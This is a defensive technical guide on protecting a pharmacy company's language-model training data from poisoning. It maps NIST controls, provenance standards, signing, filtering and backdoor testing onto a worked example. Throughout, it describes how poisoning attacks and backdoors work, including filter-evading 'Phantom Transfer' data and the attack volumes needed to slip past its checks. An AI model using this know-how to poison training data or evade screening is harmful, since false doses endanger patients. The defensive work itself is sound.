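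NIST is developing a series called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). When the draft profile came out, Megas and colleagues listed planned overlays for adapting and using generative AI, for using and fine-tuning predictive AI, and for AI agents. The first would best suit the pharmacy company, which fine-tunes another organisation's model. The overlays were still in development in January 2026, when NIST gave the workshop an update. A company should check the project's page before writing its own overlays, and replace those if NIST's final text is stricter.

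The draft profile also lists related SP 800-53 controls for each outcome, taken from an existing NIST mapping. The lists connect least privilege (AC-6) to access permissions, information integrity (SI-7) to stored data, and input validation (SI-10) to data in use. But SR-4, the provenance control, is missing from the lists for all ten supply chain outcomes and for data inventories. SR-4 is also outside the catalogue's low, moderate and high baselines, the standard sets of controls most organisations start from. A company could therefore follow both documents carefully and never adopt SR-4, the control that matches the draft's best advice.

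The wording proposed below for these four controls is for the pharmacy company and is not NIST's. The numbers are starting points that the company should adjust to its own data.

### Least privilege (AC-6)

Under AC-6, an organisation gives each user, and each program acting for a user, only the access needed for their tasks. Auditors usually look at which accounts can open or edit a system's files. At the pharmacy company, those accounts belong to a few engineers and the scraper. Pharmacists can't open the dataset, but they add to it through the correction form. The vendor's labellers, who have no account, write answers that the model will learn. The draft profile doesn't address these contributors, because its advice on permissions covers what an AI system may do, not who may influence what it learns.

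The company keeps a list of every person, supplier, website and program that can add, change, remove or label a training example. Each may contribute only to the datasets that its role requires. A second pharmacist approves every correction before training. After an account has contributed ten corrections in a quarter, a senior reviewer must also approve any further corrections from that account that quarter. Nobody who can edit stored data may approve it for training.

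The quarterly limit slows down a patient attacker. Five accounts that could otherwise submit 250 false corrections in five weeks would need 15 months to do so without involving the senior reviewer. An attacker with 25 accounts could still submit that many in one quarter, so the company also has to make accounts hard to obtain.

An auditor should choose 50 examples at random from a recent training file and ask staff to trace each one to its contributor and approver. The auditor should also ask for the number of accepted examples per account, and try to get an unapproved correction into a test copy of the training process. A written policy is weak evidence because it doesn't show what the training program accepted.

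### Information integrity (SI-7)

SI-7 covers detecting unauthorised changes to software and information, and acting on them. The usual method is to store a hash of each file and compare it later. This would detect an intruder's changes to a stored page. It wouldn't detect a page that was false when it arrived, because the company would have hashed the false version. It also wouldn't detect changes by an engineer who had permission to edit the pages and then updated the hashes.

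The choice of which data to check also matters, because training programs often shorten, combine or otherwise alter examples in memory. The stored files may therefore differ slightly from what the model learned from.

The company records a hash of every example on arrival and keeps the list where data engineers cannot change it. The training program rejects any example whose hash is not on the list. Changing an approved example requires a written reason and a second person's approval, even if the editor has write access. With each model, the company stores the hashes of its training data and the exact version of any program that altered the data. Staff do not treat a matching hash as evidence that the content is true.

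The best evidence is a demonstration. The auditor changes one digit of a dose in a test copy of the dataset and sees whether training stops. The auditor then picks a deployed model, asks staff to retrieve the dataset it was trained on, and checks that the hashes match. The company should also show who can change the list of hashes and provide a sample of approved edits, with the old and new versions of each.

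### Input validation (SI-10)

A false dose can pass every check that programmers normally make under SI-10, the control for validating inputs. NIST's guidance mentions character sets, length, numerical ranges and acceptable values. A form that accepts doses from 1 to 100 milligrams will accept 40 when the correct dose is 4. Programmers also tend to apply these checks to what users type into a running application, not to files that a training program reads in bulk.

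Checking examples one at a time also misses attacks that show up only as a pattern across many corrections, such as a repeated trigger.

Before training, a pharmacist checks every correction or purchased answer that affects a dose, an interaction or a warning against an approved reference. Software also examines each batch as a whole. It holds back groups of examples that share an unusual phrase, and unusually large groups about one medicine. The company sets the limits for these checks before it sees the batch. Web pages may supply dosage information only if they come from an approved site, and a site loses approval when it changes owner.

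The last sentence is needed because nobody can compare 10 million pages with a reference by hand. It builds on an optional SI-10 enhancement that restricts inputs to trusted sources. The ownership condition deals with expired domains.

An auditor can measure how well the checks work by planting false corrections in a test copy. Suppose the auditor plants 100 and the company catches them all. The true miss rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of catching all 100:

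(1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At a miss rate of 3%, an attacker would have to submit about 8,300 false corrections to get 250 into training. That would be very hard under the limits proposed for AC-6, so the two controls are much stronger together. The calculation assumes that the attacker's corrections resemble the examples the auditor plants. An attacker who has studied the checks will get a larger share through, so the auditor should change the planted examples each time and include some that look suspicious only as a group.

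### Provenance (SR-4)

Under SR-4, an organisation documents, monitors and maintains the provenance of chosen systems, components and "associated data". The wording covers data, but purchasing staff tend to think of equipment and software. They might file only the vendor's name and an invoice for the bought set of questions and answers. If one labeller later turned out to be dishonest, the company would be unable to find that person's answers.

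For each training example, the company records the source, the collection date, any later changes and every model trained on it. For web pages, it also records the address and the date of the domain's latest registration. The data vendor names the labelling firm and gives each labeller a permanent code. For a downloaded model, the company records the publisher, the version, the hash and what the publisher has disclosed about the training data. Staff mark missing information as unknown, and a named manager decides whether to accept the risk.

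The auditor should test these records in both directions. Staff should be able to show where a random example in the training file came from. They should also be able to start from one labeller or website and list every example it supplied and every model trained on those examples. Timing the second test is useful because the company would have to do the same work under pressure after an attack. The auditor should also ask what share of the examples have an unknown origin and who accepted them.

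Data with good provenance records can still be false. The blogger published false doses under her own name on her own site, so her pages would have a complete and accurate history. The records would help the company remove her pages once somebody noticed the problem. Tools for keeping such records differ a good deal in what they can prove.

### What MITRE ATLAS and OWASP add

SP 800-53 is organized around safeguards, which makes it easy to overlook an attack that no safeguard was designed for. MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of methods used to attack AI systems, with case studies and suggested mitigations. It has separate entries for poisoning a developer's training data and for publishing a poisoned dataset in the hope that others will download it. The pharmacy company can write beside each entry which of its controls would prevent or detect the attack, and any entry left blank shows a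 gap in its defences.

OWASP's lists are shorter and written mainly for people who build applications. They rank the main risks, explain each with examples and suggest ways to prevent it. The numbering can change between editions, so a company that cites an entry should include the year. Megas and colleagues refer to both ATLAS and OWASP in the draft profile, but unevenly. For stored data, they cite OWASP's entry on supply chains but not its entry on data and model poisoning.

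Neither ATLAS nor OWASP can replace a catalogue of controls, because much of their advice gives no way to check whether a company has followed it. One ATLAS mitigation is to "sanitize" training data by detecting and removing poisoned examples. An auditor can't tell whether a company has done this without knowing which data the company must examine, what method it must use and how many poisoned examples it may miss. OWASP's 2025 entry on poisoning includes advice to vet data vendors and monitor the training loss for signs of an attack. It doesn't define adequate vetting or a worrying change in the loss, and a few hundred poisoned documents among millions may hardly affect the loss.

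The company can turn such advice into a control by adding a procedure and a limit. For vendors, staff could answer 300 randomly chosen questions from each delivery without seeing the vendor's answers, and reject the delivery if any of the vendor's answers would endanger a patient. An auditor can check whether staff followed this procedure, and the company can estimate how many dangerous answers it could miss. If all 300 answers are safe, up to about 1% of the delivery could still be dangerous, or 500 answers out of 50,000. The test is therefore useful against careless vendors but unreliable against a saboteur who needs only 250 dangerous answers.

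A control can also be testable but ineffective. OWASP's guidance on development-time threats has listed adding more clean training data as a defence against poisoning. An auditor could easily confirm that a company had done so, but extra clean text did not stop the backdoor in the 250-document experiment.

The downloaded model is the largest risk that the four rewritten controls leave open. ATLAS and OWASP warn about models that arrive already poisoned. SR-4 would give the company the publisher's name, and SI-7 would confirm that the download matched what the publisher released, but neither would reveal a backdoor that the publisher didn't know about. The company should list this threat as open until it has tested the model's behaviour.

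## Controlling where training data comes from and whether it has changed

Before the pharmacy company trains its model on a page about a medicine, staff choose the source and a scraper collects the page. The company then stores the page, may pay someone to label it, converts it into training text and releases it to the training program. It can refuse or record the page at any of these stages.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency issued joint guidance on AI data security with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (NSA, 2025). The agencies give exact advice on cryptography, down to the type of encryption. However, they consider it impractical to prescribe precise methods for filtering false content out of web-scale data, and call such filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

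### Choosing sources

The agencies want organisations to use authoritative sources as far as possible and to check each dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in. They also suggest requiring suppliers to certify that their data is free from known compromised material. The word "known" weakens this requirement, since a supplier could honestly certify data it had never checked. The agencies are stricter about crawled web pages, and advise organisations that lack the resources to check them not to use them until there is some way to establish trust.

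The pharmacy company would then have to give up most of its 10 million pages. It could keep regulators' leaflets but would lose the everyday language in which people describe symptoms and side effects. A less laborious compromise is to vet websites instead of pages. Suppose 300 sites supply 6 million of the pages, and a pharmacist needs 20 minutes per site to find out who runs it and how it corrects errors. Vetting them all would take 100 hours. The company would take medical facts only from vetted sites. It would use other sites for general language, after removing their pages on doses, interactions and warnings. The remaining pages from those sites could still contain a backdoor.

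### What a hash and a signature show

The company can use a cryptographic hash function to tell whether anyone changes a page after the scraper collects it. The function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, always gives the same file the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files share one. The string for "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop to the sentence produces a string that begins ef537f25.

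Suppose a page correctly gives a maximum dose of 4 mg. The check has three steps:

1. The scraper computes the page's hash on arrival and adds it to a list.
2. The training program computes the hash again from the stored copy.
3. If somebody has changed the 4 to 40 in between, the two hashes differ and the program rejects the page.

A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so a list of hashes for 10 million pages would need only about 320 megabytes. But an attacker who can edit both a page and the list can replace the old hash with one that matches the altered page.

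A digital signature protects the list. The signer holds a private key, which stays secret, and gives out a matching public key. When the data vendor delivers its questions and answers, the process is as follows:

1. The vendor hashes every file and puts the hashes in a list, often called a manifest.
2. The vendor's software uses the private key to compute a signature for the manifest.
3. The company uses the public key to check that the signature fits the manifest.
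4. The company hashes the delivered files and compares the results with the manifest.

An attacker without the private key can't make a valid signature for an altered manifest. But the company must get the public key through a channel it trusts, or an attacker could supply a false key along with the false data.

The table shows what these checks reveal about an answer that should give a maximum dose of 4 mg.

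| What happened | Do the hashes match? | Is the signature valid? | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A labeller wrote 4 mg and nobody changed it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An intruder changed the file to 40 mg | No | Yes | No |
| An intruder changed the file and the manifest | Yes | No | No |
| A dishonest labeller wrote 40 mg before the vendor signed | Yes | Yes | No |

In the last case, the hash shows that the file is unchanged and the signature shows that the vendor vouched for it, but neither shows that the answer was honest when the vendor recorded it.

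In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Stokes, England and Kane (2021) designed a system of signed manifests for datasets, training software and finished models. They hashed large datasets in chunks so a program could check several parts at once. They observed that dataset publishers rarely offered more than an MD5 hash on a website. MD5 is an older function that attackers can defeat, and an intruder who controls the website can replace the hash as well as the data. The paper's title overstates the system's protection, which covers only poisoning that happens after somebody has signed the data.

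The NSA and its partners ask organisations to sign the original version of their data, and anyone who later revises it to sign the revision. They recommend signature methods that should withstand quantum computers. Most of the labour goes into managing the signing keys, which the organisation has to issue, keep secret and cancel when staff leave.

### When a listed page changes

Hashes directly address the problem of expired web addresses, provided that publishers record them and downloaders check them. Carlini and colleagues found that only two of the ten image datasets they studied initially came with hashes. For each of those two, only one of the six most popular download scripts checked them.

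Strict checking can exclude much of a dataset. Carlini and colleagues compared 3.3 million images collected in 2018 with what the same links returned in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical. A downloader who insisted on matching hashes would have lost about 60% of the images that were still available. Many changes were probably harmless, since resizing or recompressing an image is enough to alter its hash. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes and would keep more images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes the looser test.

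Web pages change even more easily, because adverts and dates differ between visits. The company can reduce false alarms by hashing only the main text. It should also keep the hash of the full page in case it later needs to show exactly what the scraper received.

Even a real change in the text may be an improvement. If a regulator lowers a maximum dose, its updated page will fail the check just as a hijacked page would, and discarding it would leave the model with the old, more dangerous figure. The agencies advise publishers of link lists to collect the data again periodically and either remove changed items or flag them for review. For medical pages, the company should choose review and hold back both versions until a pharmacist has compared them.

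Comparing hashes can't detect a page like the blogger's, which was already false when the company first collected it. To guard against such pages, the company has to choose sites carefully, limit what each can contribute and check the content.

### Waiting before accepting an editable page

Time can remove some falsehoods from sites that other people correct. Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order, so that an attacker couldn't time an edit to get into the published copy. Editors of the English edition took 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism. If the copying took 24 hours, the share of bad edits that got into the copy before an editor undid them would be about

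2.5 / 24 ≈ 0.10, or 10%

Their other proposal was to make the copy, wait, and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that editors undo from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many in the published copy.

Attackers could do better than these figures by using new accounts to restore their edits or choosing articles that few people watch. Subtle changes that look correct to a human editor would also survive. The NSA and its partners recommend both measures with a similar warning. Carlini and colleagues told Wikipedia about their proposals but did not report that it had adopted either.

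Old versions of Wikipedia articles are public, so the pharmacy company can use the latest version of each article that stood unchanged for seven days, without waiting for Wikipedia to act. The text will be less current, especially for articles that people edit often, so recalls and urgent warnings should come directly from regulators. Waiting doesn't help when the attacker owns the site, because nobody else can correct it.

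### Limiting what any one source contributes

If about 250 poisoned pages are enough for an attack, limiting the number of pages taken from each website forces the attacker to use more sites. A limit of 50 pages per site would require five sites, and a limit of ten would require 25. This is a weak barrier, because a new web address may cost only about $10 a year. The company should therefore apply the limit to each owner instead of each address where it can identify the owner, and treat all newly registered sites as a single source.

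A low limit also removes good data. A limit of ten would discard almost all of a regulator's 20,000 leaflets. Vetted sites can have higher limits, provided the scraper leaves out their comment sections, where anyone can post. The company should also limit each owner's share of the pages about any one drug. Otherwise, an attacker could stay well below the overall limit and still supply most of the training data about a rare drug.

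For crawled data, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, and the NSA and its partners repeat the idea. Counting websites isn't enough, since the Pravda network could put the same claim on dozens of its own. A hundred honest pharmacies may also have copied their text from one leaflet, so their agreement adds little evidence. The agencies also advise removing duplicates before training. Before doing so, the company should record how many independent owners made each claim.

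Requiring sources to agree reduces coverage most where information is scarce. A new or rarely used medicine may have only one reliable source, often the regulator or the manufacturer. A pharmacist should approve such pages individually, because a rule requiring three sources would exclude them.

### Recording storage, labelling and later changes

For stored data, the NSA and its partners ask for encryption, access limits and a signed, append-only database, in which people can add entries but not overwrite old ones. If somebody permanently edits an example, the database should keep the edited version as a new entry with a note of what changed. This uses more storage and can conflict with a duty to delete data. The agencies accept that some old material will have to be deleted. A company could delete the content but keep its hash and a record of who removed it, if the law allows.

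OWASP recommends keeping data in separate areas and restricting access more tightly in the area used for training. An intruder who gets into the storage for scraped data then can't write directly to the approved dataset. This is less convenient for engineers, who have to pass data through a check instead of editing it in place.

The joint guidance has little about dishonest labellers. A sensible control is to have two people independently answer each question about a dose, interaction or warning, and to send disagreements to a pharmacist. If two of a vendor's 100 labellers are working together and the vendor assigns the second labeller at random, about 1% of either one's false answers would go to the other, so roughly five out of 500 would get through. The control nearly doubles the labelling bill for those questions, and it fails if labellers can choose their own work.

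Each step that transforms the data also needs a record, because cleaning and shortening text can remove a warning or join two unrelated sentences. A useful record lists the program, its input file and its output file, with a hash of each. If each step's output hash matches the next step's input hash, an auditor can trace an example from the scraper to the training program. A mismatch means that something unrecorded happened between the steps.

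### Standards for provenance records

Many datasets lack even basic records. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research project, found licensing and attribution problems across widely used datasets. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites this work and warns that missing metadata undermines any later claim about training.

Several existing standards can describe a dataset's history, as *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) explains. W3C PROV and OpenLineage describe data, the activities that used it and what those activities produced. Tools from software development can add signatures to such records. With in-toto, whoever carries out a step signs a statement about it, called an attestation, so a consumer can check that the expected people did the expected steps in order. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a consumer can trust the record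 of how a program was built. Sigstore makes signing easier.

In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) extended these methods from software to datasets and models. Their prototype, built at Intel, requires a signed record for every transformation and runs each one inside protected hardware that can attest to which program ran. They tested it by fine-tuning two small language models. The design is meant to guard against dishonest computing providers and model-sharing sites, and would let a customer detect whether someone had altered the data along the way.

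### Signed models

Signing is further along for models than for datasets. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). In June it published the format as a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). One signature covers a list of hashes for all the files in a bundle, which can include datasets (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). Fields describing the sources of training data were planned but not yet included.

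The clearest evidence of adoption comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also describes work to bring the format to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry coalition CoSAI, recommends signing a model as soon as training ends. If the developer signs only at publication, an insider could tamper with the model before then, and the signature would cover the altered version. The user should check the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it. A model with a backdoor can still have a valid signature, and CoSAI acknowledges that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance or robustness.

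Signatures also lose much of their value when people run a modified copy. Many users download quantised models, which store each parameter with fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Third parties often do the quantisation, and the original developer's signature doesn't cover the result. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of quantised models on the sharing site Hugging Face. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the quantisation and check that it produced the same file.

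This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the file format has no field for some of the information needed to reproduce the compressed files. When Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings for four of the collections, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly. The publishers were probably honest, but a user couldn't have confirmed this from the published record. The pharmacy company can avoid the problem by downloading the developer's signed original and doing any compression itself.

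### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components. An AI version also lists models and datasets. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) agreed on minimum contents for the AI version. For each dataset, it should include a hash, the data's origin, the collection method, and the steps used to clean and label it. These contents are voluntary and add to those of an ordinary bill of materials. CISA published minimum contents for the ordinary version in July, in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

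Publishers do not yet disclose enough to fill in an AI bill of materials properly. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an OWASP tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face. The required fields, which identify the model and structure the document, were always complete. AI-specific fields, such as known limitations and safety risks, were often sparse or empty. Because the researchers generated the documents themselves, the study measures how much publishers disclose, not how many have adopted bills of materials.

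Even a complete list would be only a record, and OWASP points out that it "blocks nothing" until an organisation builds a check that reads it. The pharmacy company could, for example, refuse to train on any dataset whose entry lacks a hash or a named source.

The table summarises where these standards stood in late 2026.

| Standard | Use for training data | State | Evidence of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
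| W3C PROV and OpenLineage | Describe where data came from and what happened to it | Available for data pipelines in general | No figures for training data |
| in-toto and SLSA | Signed records of each step | Established for software; SLSA has reached OpenSSF's "graduated" status | Prototypes such as Atlas |
| OMS | Signed hashes of model files and, optionally, datasets | Specification published in June 2025 | All of NVIDIA's models in NGC |
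| CycloneDX ML-BOM | Lists models and datasets | Part of an Ecma International standard, ECMA-424 | OWASP's generator uses the format, but disclosure is thin |
| G7 minimum elements | Set the contents of a bill of materials | Voluntary, published in May 2026 | Too recent to judge |
| ISO/IEC 5181 | Data provenance | OWASP still lists it as a work item | None yet |

The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones*, which announced SLSA's new status, also reported a new group focused on the provenance of models throughout their life. For now, a company that buys data will probably have to specify the records it wants instead of relying on a standard. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating any of these documents as proof that a system is safe.

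### Releasing data and feedback to training

The NSA and its partners want the program to verify the database's certificate just before training. If the check fails, staff should stop the run and audit the whole database. Verifying the certificate catches tampering in storage, but false corrections need a separate check.

The agencies ask organisations to protect user feedback as carefully as other training data and to retest the model whenever they add any. OWASP recommends that different people write, review and deploy the material that shapes an agent after its initial training, including feedback datasets. The pharmacy company can apply this rule by holding corrections in a separate store that the training program can't read. After a second pharmacist approves them, another employee releases the batch.

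Reviewing 600 corrections a week at three minutes each would take 30 hours. The company could also retrain monthly instead of weekly, which would give an attacker fewer chances to see what worked and adjust, but users would wait longer for improvements. Urgent corrections shouldn't wait for training. The company can put them in a short list of fixed answers that the assistant shows in place of its own. A pharmacist must approve that list too, but removing a false entry takes effect at once.

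### A control plan for the pharmacy company

The figures below are starting points, to adjust once the company knows how much good data each control removes.

| Source | Before accepting the data | While storing or changing it | Before training | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly corrections | Require individual logins; use a separate store | Record the author and reviewer | Pharmacist approves; another employee releases a monthly batch | About 30 hours of review a week; slower updates |
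| Scraped pages | Take medical facts only from vetted sites; limit each owner; wait seven days on editable sites | Hash the full page and the main text; review changes | Reject any page that is not on the signed list | About 100 hours of vetting; less data on rare medicines |
| Purchased answers | Require a signed delivery and a code for each labeller | Have a second labeller answer safety questions | Pharmacist settles disagreements | Nearly double the labelling fee for those questions |
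| Downloaded model | Get the signed original from its developer | Record all fine-tuning and compression | Check the signature again before loading | A smaller choice of models |
| Data that staff can edit | Limit access to people who need it | Keep an append-only log and separate areas | Two people approve each release | Slower repairs and more storage |

The company should start with the corrections, because they carry the greatest risk and a review queue needs no new technology. It should begin hashing pages at the same time, since it can't later record what a page contained last month. Staff can then vet websites in order of size. The vendor may not agree to sign its deliveries until the contract comes up for renewal, but until then the company can hash each delivery on arrival and keep the original file.

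## Screening data and testing models for poisoning

A vetted website can publish a false dose, and the company's signed list will protect the false page from later changes. To catch the false dose, the company has to examine the page's content or the trained model's behavior. It can filter the data before training, trace a bad answer back to the examples behind it, or test the finished model. Each of these methods assumes something about what the poison looks like.

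### What filters look for

An outlier filter removes examples that differ from the rest. It may count unusual words, measure how unpredictable the text is, or turn each page into a list of numbers and look for pages that lie far from the others. This works only when poisoned pages look unusual. A duplicate filter removes pages that closely resemble each other, which works only when the attacker has reused text. An attacker can defeat the first filter by writing ordinary prose and the second by rewording every page, which takes little effort with a language model. An outlier filter can also remove legitimate pages on unusual subjects, such as a rarely used medicine.

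Filters work well against conspicuous poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two on a dataset whose poisoned examples contained the made-up word "BadMagick". A word-frequency filter caught every poisoned example with no false alarms. A language model that looked for suspicious examples also caught them all, but wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones.

They then made poisoned data without any such word. They told a model to admire a subject, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to everyday questions, and deleted every answer that detectably referred to the subject. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour it. No filter caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate at which the filters flag clean ones. Telling the language-model filter exactly how the attack worked made little difference. Paraphrasing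 every answer usually weakened the effect but did not remove it.

This attack is a poor fit for the company's scraped pages. The main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, not the number. The attack also planted a preference, whereas a false dose normally has to appear in the text, where a pharmacist can see it. The result matters more for the purchased answers, since one dishonest vendor could write the whole set.

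*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports that poison written as ordinary prose usually worked better than poison that imitated an agent's conversations. A filter that looks for strange formatting in scraped pages would therefore tend to catch the less effective kind.

### What a filter's mistakes cost

Suppose the company has a filter that catches 90% of poisoned pages and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. With 250 poisoned pages among 10 million, the results are:

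- poisoned pages flagged: 250 × 0.90 = 225
- poisoned pages missed: 250 − 225 = 25
- clean pages flagged: 9,999,750 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000

Only about one flagged page in 445 is poisoned. At a minute per page, one person would need about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks, to read all the flagged pages. People also become careless when they see hundreds of harmless pages for every bad one. If reviewers wrongly cleared a fifth of the poisoned pages, 45 would go back into the dataset, in addition to the 25 that the filter missed.

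The company could delete all the flagged pages unread and lose only 1% of its clean data. That would be worthwhile if the loss were spread evenly, but an outlier filter might remove most of the dataset's information about a rare medicine. A sensible compromise is to delete flagged pages of general text and have a pharmacist read only those about medicines that few other pages cover.

Adding a second filter with the same error rates gives the company a choice:

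| Rule for flagging a page | Clean pages flagged | Poisoned pages flagged | Poisoned pages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter flags it | 100,000 | 225 | 25 |
| Both filters flag it | 1,000 | about 202 | about 48 |
| Either filter flags it | 199,000 | about 247 | about 3 |

Requiring both filters to flag a page reduces the reading to about 20 hours but nearly doubles the number of missed pages. These figures assume that the filters make unrelated mistakes. If both filters look for odd words, they will miss the same well-written pages, so the second one will add little.

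The same filter is far more useful on the weekly corrections. If ten of 600 corrections are false, it flags nine of them and about six genuine ones, so most of the corrections it flags are false. A pharmacist already reviews every correction and could give the flagged ones a second look.

### Tracing an answer back to the data

If a tester finds that the assistant gives 40 mg as the maximum dose of a medicine whose limit is 4 mg, the company should first search its dataset for pages that mention both the medicine and the wrong figure. If the search finds nothing, the company can try to estimate which training examples made the wrong answer more likely.

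The direct test would be to remove one example, retrain the model and see whether the answer changed. Nobody can do that 10 million times. Attribution methods use a shortcut based on gradients. An example's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss on that example fastest. A training step on example *z*, with step size η, moves the parameters by −η*g*(*z*), where *g*(*z*) is the gradient. The loss on the wrong answer *q* then changes by about

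−η *g*(*z*) · *g*(*q*)

The product is large and positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, which means training on *z* made the wrong answer more likely. The company can add up these values over several saved versions of the model and rank the examples by the total.

Attribution starts from a bad answer that someone has already seen, so it can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered. It also works best when a few examples had a large effect. If 250 poisoned pages each had a small effect, harmless pages about the same medicine may rank above them. So a high rank is a reason to check a page, but it isn't evidence that the page's author was malicious.

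The investigator also needs the training data. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *ToxScreen* that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples, and that outsiders inspecting an open model often can't access its data. The pharmacy company can trace the effects of its own fine-tuning but not what happened before it downloaded the model.

### A vote that limits each example's influence

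Neither filters nor attribution can promise that a given number of poisoned examples will fail. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, designed a defence that can, for models that choose among fixed answers. With 50 models, it works as follows:

1. A hash of each training example decides which of 50 groups it joins. Because the hash depends only on that example, adding other examples can't move it.
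2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
3. All 50 models answer each question, and the answer with the most votes wins.

Adding or removing one example changes one group, so it can change only one model's vote. Suppose 34 models predict that two medicines interact dangerously and 16 predict that they don't. Each model that switches to the minority answer cuts the lead of 18 by two. After eight switches, the vote is 26 to 24, and the majority still predicts a dangerous interaction. After nine, the vote is tied at 25, and a tie-breaking rule fixed in advance decides the result.

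The warning is therefore guaranteed to stay the same if up to eight examples are added or removed, or up to nine if ties go to "dangerous". An edited example counts as two changes because its new version may join a different group, so the guarantee covers up to four edits under either tie rule. It holds whatever the examples contain. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection extends to backdoors, provided the attacker has to poison training data to plant them.

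Voting can guarantee protection against at most half as many poisoned pages as there are models. To withstand 250 added pages, the company would need at least 500 models, all agreeing, and each would train on only 20,000 of the 10 million pages. Goldblum and colleagues therefore describe voting as a defence that assumes poisoned examples make up a small share of the dataset.

Models trained on small groups of data are also less accurate. Levine and Feizi tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes and on which ordinary classifiers exceed 90% accuracy. With 50 models, the vote was correct for 70% of test images, and for at least half of them it was guaranteed to stay correct after up to nine changes to the training data. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 56% and the guarantee to five changes, because the individual models were much less reliable.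 The method did much better on handwritten digits, which are easier to classify. With 3,000 models, it reached 93% accuracy, and the vote was guaranteed to stay correct for at least half of the test images after up to 509 changes.

Later work has improved the vote without removing this trade-off. In *Run-Off Election*, Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) added a second round between the two leading answers that also considers how confident each model is. This raised the share of answers that were both correct and guaranteed by up to 3–4% with the standard methods, and by more with a boosted version. Their tests also used small image datasets.

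The drawbacks are much greater for a large language model. A model trained on a fiftieth of the text would be much worse, and giving each of the 50 models a full-sized dataset would require 50 times the data and training. The developer would also have to run all 50 models for every answer. Chatbots rarely word an answer identically, so there may be no matching answers to count.

Fine-tuning 50 copies of one downloaded model would be cheaper, but a backdoor in that model would be in every copy, and the guarantee would not cover it. The pharmacy company could still afford to use voting for one narrow task. For example, it could train small classifiers from scratch to decide whether two medicines interact.

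### Testing the model's answers

An ordinary accuracy test asks the model a fixed set of questions and counts the right answers. If one question in 100,000 contains the trigger, a test of 1,000 questions has about a 1% chance of including one. Even then, one wrong answer lowers the score by only a tenth of a percentage point.

Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The models' average accuracy on four standard tests stayed within roughly 2.5% of that of clean models. Scores on one of the tests, which measures truthfulness, shifted by up to 10% for some kinds of backdoor. The researchers suggest using such shifts as a warning sign, but measuring them requires a clean model trained in the same way, which someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have.

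A behavioural test instead checks the model for a particular harm. The company can ask the model for the maximum dose of every medicine and use a program to compare the answers with an approved reference. Testing interactions takes longer because 3,000 medicines form about 4.5 million pairs, but the company can start with the pairs known to be dangerous. These tests can expose false facts that the model states without a trigger, provided the reference is right and the false answer doesn't depend on unusual wording.

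Backdoors are harder to find because the tester has to guess the trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion sequences of three tokens, which would take about 4,000 years to try at 1,000 a second. Testers therefore try only plausible candidates, which for the pharmacy company would include product codes, brand names and phrases that are suspiciously common in the training data.

Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 single tokens plus the real trigger, and ranked them by how often each produced the harmful behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Including the real trigger made the task easier than it would be for a real tester, who also might not know which behaviour to look for. Three methods that built likely triggers step by step never recovered the real one. They tended to produce strings that break a model's safety training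 whether or not it has a backdoor.

Another method, which needs no list of candidate triggers, feeds the model's answers back as new prompts in the hope that the trigger will appear. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), the trigger appeared in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the testers repeated a prompt. Both methods failed to find a trigger in one of the six models, so even hundreds of rounds without one would not show that a model is clean.

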